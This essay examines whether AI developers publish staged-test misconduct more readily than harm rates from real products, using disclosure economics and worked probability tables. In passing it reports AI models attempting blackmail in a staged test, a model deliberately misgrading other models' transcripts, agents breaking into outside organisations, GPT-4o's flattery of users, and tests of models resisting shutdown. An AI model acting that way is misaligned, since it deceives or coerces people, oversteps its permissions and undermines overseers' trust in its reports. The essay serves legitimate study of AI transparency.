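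The blackmail disclosure has the best record overall, but this is partly because it reports a test the developer ran in private. A developer will nearly always be the first to report such a test, and it can publish the code because the code contains no customer messages.

Rates make a fairer comparison, since a developer can count faults in real conversations without releasing the conversations. Anthropic did this in its disempowerment study, which is closer in openness to its blackmail study than to OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. So openness depends on the company as well as the kind of finding. Google's long silence about its model's break-ins, which did not involve chatbot users, also supports this conclusion.

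The claim of a publication asymmetry holds in a narrower form. Developers readily count how often a model misbehaves in a staged test, but they seldom count how often a product harms someone. Reports that developers have withheld or reshaped research also give reason to doubt that published work of either kind gives a full account.

### Does alarm cost a company less?

Strauss and colleagues argue that a company's records of real use can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, which no firm wants to make public. They regard keeping these records secret as a rational response to competition and the risk of lawsuits. A test of whether a model will attempt blackmail contains no record of an injured customer, so publishing its results carries less legal risk.

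Their examples are less convincing than the general argument. They point out that Meta let its chatbots engage in explicit romantic roleplay even after families had sued Character.ai, and that OpenAI relaxed its image generator's limits on depicting real people. These decisions suggest that the companies accepted more risk to make their products more attractive, but they don't show that either company suppressed a finding.

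Some critics go further and argue that raising alarm makes money, either by advertising what a model can do or by winning favourable regulation. The advertising theory fits some disclosures much better than others. Security teams will pay for hacking skill, and OpenAI's first post about Hugging Face invited them to apply for access. Blackmail is a poor advertisement because it takes little skill once a model has read the right emails, and a company choosing an office assistant mostly wants one that follows instructions. Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview deliberately misgraded transcripts is an even worse advertisement, because it suggests that customers can't trust the model to check other models' work.

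On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" built on fear, in a post on X quoted by Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means bending public rules to a company's advantage, whereas industry capture concerns research. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that he was responding to Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark called the attack "perplexing", The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

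A week later, Anthropic's chief executive gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that damaging startups would make no sense because Anthropic works with tens of thousands of them and counts them among its most important customers. He had already told KQED that the company didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*).

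This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush small companies, although the exemption still leaves smaller developers of very powerful models with some duties. It is a weaker answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to hold back fast-growing companies. Amodei stated that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, so a successful newcomer could cross the threshold quickly and face rules that older companies already had the staff to handle.

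The law would do little to hurt Anthropic's largest rivals, though, because they already followed similar practices, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). The same article reports nearly the opposite complaint from an investor, who thinks Amodei has fed public hostility to AI, which contributes to opposition to new data centres and makes business harder for AI companies.

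Both complaints could be true if fear shrinks the whole market but gives Anthropic a larger share of it. Anthropic would then profit only if it gained more from regulation than it lost from public hostility, and it needs data centres as much as its competitors do. If the investor is right, the warnings have also hurt Anthropic's business, which undermines the assumption that they cost a company little.

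### Testing the theory against each company's revenue

If companies avoid discussing problems that threaten their revenue, the topics they avoid would depend on what they sell. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, many of which want agents that can work with little supervision, so it would be most reluctant to discuss misbehaving agents. OpenAI earns much of its income from people who pay for ChatGPT, so it would be most reluctant to discuss harm to people who use its chatbot.

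| Company and subject | What the revenue theory leads one to expect | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on business agents | Reluctance | Published the blackmail study and its agents' break-ins |
| Anthropic on chatbot users | More openness | Published rates for emotional use, disempowerment and sycophancy |
| OpenAI on agents | More openness | Reported fully on Hugging Face, but outsiders revealed several other incidents |
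| OpenAI on chatbot users | Reluctance | Admitted its mistake with GPT-4o and published estimates of distress, but gave no rate of flattery or bad replies |

Anthropic's reports on agents count against the theory. They covered the kind of product its main customers were buying, and in one the company advised those customers to have a person approve any irreversible action. Amodei also says Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. That decision wasn't about publishing research, but it suggests the company doesn't always put sales first.

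The type of evidence Anthropic publishes matches its revenue more closely than the subjects it covers do. Its rates for emotional use and disempowerment come from its consumer app, which brings in much less revenue than its business customers do. It has published staged tests of agents and accounts of accidents during its own evaluations. A study of agents comparable to the consumer studies would report how often they misbehave at work inside customers' companies, and that figure could seriously hurt sales. However, business contracts may limit how closely Anthropic can study such work, so privacy could explain the pattern just as well.

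OpenAI's record is mixed evidence that protecting revenue explains the difference. It published unflattering estimates of distress among ChatGPT users, but not how often ChatGPT handled those users badly. Nathan Lambert, whom the AI Disclosures Project quotes, thinks OpenAI's culture favours useful answers over "engagement farming", even if this limits what it earns. He wrote this in spring 2025, before the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo setting a target for more daily users.

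### When companies publish bad news

Economists have long studied when companies voluntarily reveal unflattering information. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces the best-known answer to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981. Grossman and Milgrom found that, under certain conditions, a company will reveal nearly everything because buyers assume the worst if it stays silent.

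Suppose each company has one finding, and buyers who knew about it would rate the company somewhere from 0 to 100, with every rating equally likely. Buyers who hear nothing might at first assume the average, 50. A company whose finding would earn it more than 50 would then publish to avoid being underrated. Buyers would realise that silence meant a rating below 50, and lower their guess to 25. Companies with findings between 25 and 50 would then want to publish too, and so on until only a company with the worst possible finding had no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling.

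Unravelling stops early if publishing has a cost, as Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia showed in the early 1980s. The cost might be legal review, lost sales or help given to a competitor. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of notes from a Stanford course, gives the rule. Call the cost c, and let T be the value at which the company doesn't care whether it publishes. Publishing that finding is worth T − c. Staying silent is worth the average of all the findings the company withholds, which is T ÷ 2 when values are spread evenly from 0 upwards. Therefore:

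T − c = T ÷ 2, so T = 2c

| Cost of publishing (c) | Company withholds findings worth less than | Share of findings published |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 20 | 80% |
| 30 | 60 | 40% |
| 50 or more | 100 | None |

Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a staged result costs a company 10 and publishing a rate of harm among its customers costs 30. The company might then publish 80 percent of its staged results but only 40 percent of its findings about customers, even if the two sets were equally unflattering. A company can therefore publish more of its staged results without any desire to spread fear.

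The formula doesn't show whether the cost comes from lost sales or from lawsuits, but reducing the risk of lawsuits could help to separate the two. Strauss and colleagues compare the legal protection they want for developers with the protection American banks have when they report suspicious transactions in good faith. If developers received such protection and soon published many more rates of harm, lawsuits had probably been a large part of the cost. If they still didn't publish these rates, lost sales would become a more likely explanation.

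A company may also stay silent when publishing costs nothing. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines why managers withhold information that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. Smith explains that outsiders can't distinguish a manager with bad news from one with no news, so they don't assume the worst. In the example above, if there is a one-in-four chance that the company never learned anything, it can withhold findings worth less than about 33. If the chance is one in two, the threshold rises to about 41.

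This fits emotional harm well. Before OpenAI began searching conversations for signs of distress, outsiders couldn't have known whether the company had no figures or was keeping them private.

In a later article, *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye calls information proprietary if releasing it would reduce the company's future cash flow. Critics in effect claim that information about product harms is proprietary in this sense and that information about blackmail in a fictional office scenario mostly isn't.

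### Where the theory fails

The theory of unravelling depends on buyers being suspicious of silence, and many people aren't. Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) found that players in a laboratory game withheld unfavourable private information, and that many of the players on the other side weren't sceptical enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. This makes silence more attractive. If a quarter of buyers assumed that a silent company was average, a company with a publishing cost of 10 would withhold every finding worth less than 36, instead of less than 20. ChatGPT's users are unlikely to get that feedback, because they rarely learn what OpenAI decided not to publish.

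The simple version also leaves out the effect of one company's disclosure on its competitors. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers. Some cigarettes were less harmful than others, but every maker was reluctant to reveal long-term harm because the news would have reduced demand for all brands. A developer whose chatbot caused less dependence than its rivals' might keep quiet for the same reason. Yet Anthropic published blackmail rates for 16 models from several companies, so fear of harming the industry's reputation doesn't always prevent disclosure.

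A fixed cost is also unrealistic, since a higher rate of harm would probably bring more lawsuits. A single number also can't represent how a finding affects a company's reputation. For example, a blackmail result may make buyers trust a model less but convince investors that it is powerful.

These simple models fail most seriously in predicting that a company never publishes its worst news, since real companies sometimes do. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, acknowledges this problem in models where managers care only about the company's current market value. Smith suggests that a manager might disclose bad news anyway to build a reputation for candour, to avoid a lawsuit for speaking too late, or because of the effect on later sales.

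Several motives could have influenced OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in and was already investigating, so silence might have delayed exposure only briefly. Anthropic had less reason to fear exposure when it found its own agents' break-ins, because the affected organisations hadn't noticed them. A wish to be known for candour, or a real commitment to it, explains Anthropic's disclosure better than fear of exposure does.

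### Other explanations for the gap

Product harms differ from staged misconduct in ways unrelated to protecting sales, most obviously in that users can see some of them. Anyone could notice GPT-4o's flattery on the day of the update, but nobody outside Anthropic could have known about the blackmail test before the company reported it. This explains why outsiders reported the flattery first, even if OpenAI had no wish to hide it. It also suggests that emotional dependence is a better test of openness than obvious flattery, because it develops slowly and in private, and a company could probably say nothing about it without anyone noticing.

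Fear of lawsuits probably explains more of the missing numbers than protecting revenue does, since injured users could cite those numbers in court. But OpenAI published its weekly estimates after the Raine family had sued, so legal risk doesn't always stop a company from publishing. The two motives overlap, because the fear of lawsuits is partly financial. The distinction still matters, because legal protection would reduce that fear but do little about the desire to protect revenue.

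The difficulty of proving cause is a better excuse for missing totals than privacy. In the blackmail study, researchers could remove the threat to the model and see that the blackmail stopped. A developer that finds a delusional user in its records can't observe how that person would have fared without the chatbot, so it may not know how much harm its product has done.

Even so, developers could learn more than they have. OpenAI could have used its A/B test of the GPT-4o update to check whether the new version agreed with false statements more often. That would have shown the update's effect on flattery without following users for months, so the difficulty in this case came from what OpenAI chose to measure.

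Researchers' own priorities are another possible cause, as the critics partly accept. Strauss and colleagues attribute the neglect of deployed products both to commercial incentives and to concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently cripple its future. They argue that this concern, in which the model itself is the main source of danger, shaped alignment research at the companies and later spread to university centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Researchers who worry about AI escaping human control will naturally build tests in which a model resists shutdown, regardless of who employs them.

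This is a better explanation of why alarming papers exist than of what product reports leave out. It is also hard to separate from financial motives, because companies decide which researchers to hire. Strauss and colleagues note that some of OpenAI's early work examined deployed systems, before the company shifted its focus to existential risk and profitable applications. Both shifts happened at the same company, so their timing doesn't show which cause mattered more.

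The press widens the gap further by preferring stories about AI models blackmailing people to stories about models complying with harmful requests. This affects what the public hears, but it can't explain why a company never published a particular number.

Together, these explanations are plausible enough that critics can't attribute the gap to revenue alone. But a few omissions are hard to explain without it. OpenAI's GPT-4o postmortem left out the flattering version's effect on how often people came back and the company's reason for not restoring an older, less sycophantic version. OpenAI could have reported either one without exposing private conversations or proving that anyone had been harmed. Caution about future lawsuits could also have played a part, but both omissions concern the connection between flattery and commercial success.

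### How much a costly disclosure proves

Some disclosures distinguish an independent developer from a captured one much better than others. In the invented example below, an independent developer publishes what its researchers find unless there is a strong reason not to, and a captured developer publishes only what suits its business. The likelihood ratio is the chance that an independent developer would make a given disclosure divided by the chance that a captured one would. The last column is calculated for a reader who starts out thinking the two kinds of developer are equally likely.

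| What the developer publishes | Chance if independent | Chance if captured | Likelihood ratio | Reader's confidence that it is independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A staged result that costs it little | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Advice to limit use of a promising product | 70% | 35% | 2 | 67% |
| The rate at which its main product harms users | 60% | 6% | 10 | 91% |

The independent developer is less likely to publish the rate of harm than the staged result, because it also has to consider legal risk. Publishing the rate is still much stronger evidence of independence, because the captured developer would almost never do it.

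Many disclosures that don't hurt the business can seem like stronger evidence than they are. If ten staged results were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, together they would raise a reader's confidence from 50 to 86 percent. But they aren't independent if they all follow from one decision that such papers do no harm to the business. In that case, after the first few results, each additional one should raise the reader's confidence very little.

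Even a disclosure that could cost a developer revenue is weaker evidence if the developer made it under pressure. If a lawsuit and a federal inquiry raised the captured developer's chance of publishing the rate of harm from 6 to 30 percent, the ratio would fall from 10 to 2, and the reader's confidence would fall from 91 to 67 percent. OpenAI published its weekly estimates under this kind of pressure.

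A developer's silence is also evidence, but it may be weaker evidence than critics think. In the example, a reader who sees no published rate of harm should be about 30 percent confident that the developer is independent, assuming the developer has measured the rate. If each type of developer had only an even chance of having measured it, the reader's confidence should fall less, to about 42 percent.

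Placing a real disclosure in this table takes judgment. The blackmail percentages by themselves probably belong near the top, though they would move down if the investor is right that such warnings hurt AI companies. Anthropic's advice about supervising agents is stronger evidence, since the company was asking customers to give up part of what they were paying for. Its researchers' finding that users often prefer conversations that may mislead them is also stronger, because it showed a commercial reason not to fix the problem. That finding would have been stronger still if it had come from a company that depended mainly on those users.

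These ratios apply only to the decision to publish. A company can also influence research earlier, when it decides what to study. Dranove and Jin mention that a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish all of them. A developer could likewise publish every result and still shape the research by funding many studies of sabotage and few of dependence. Journalists would find no suppressed paper, so the developer's research budgets and staffing would be better evidence of industry capture than its publications.
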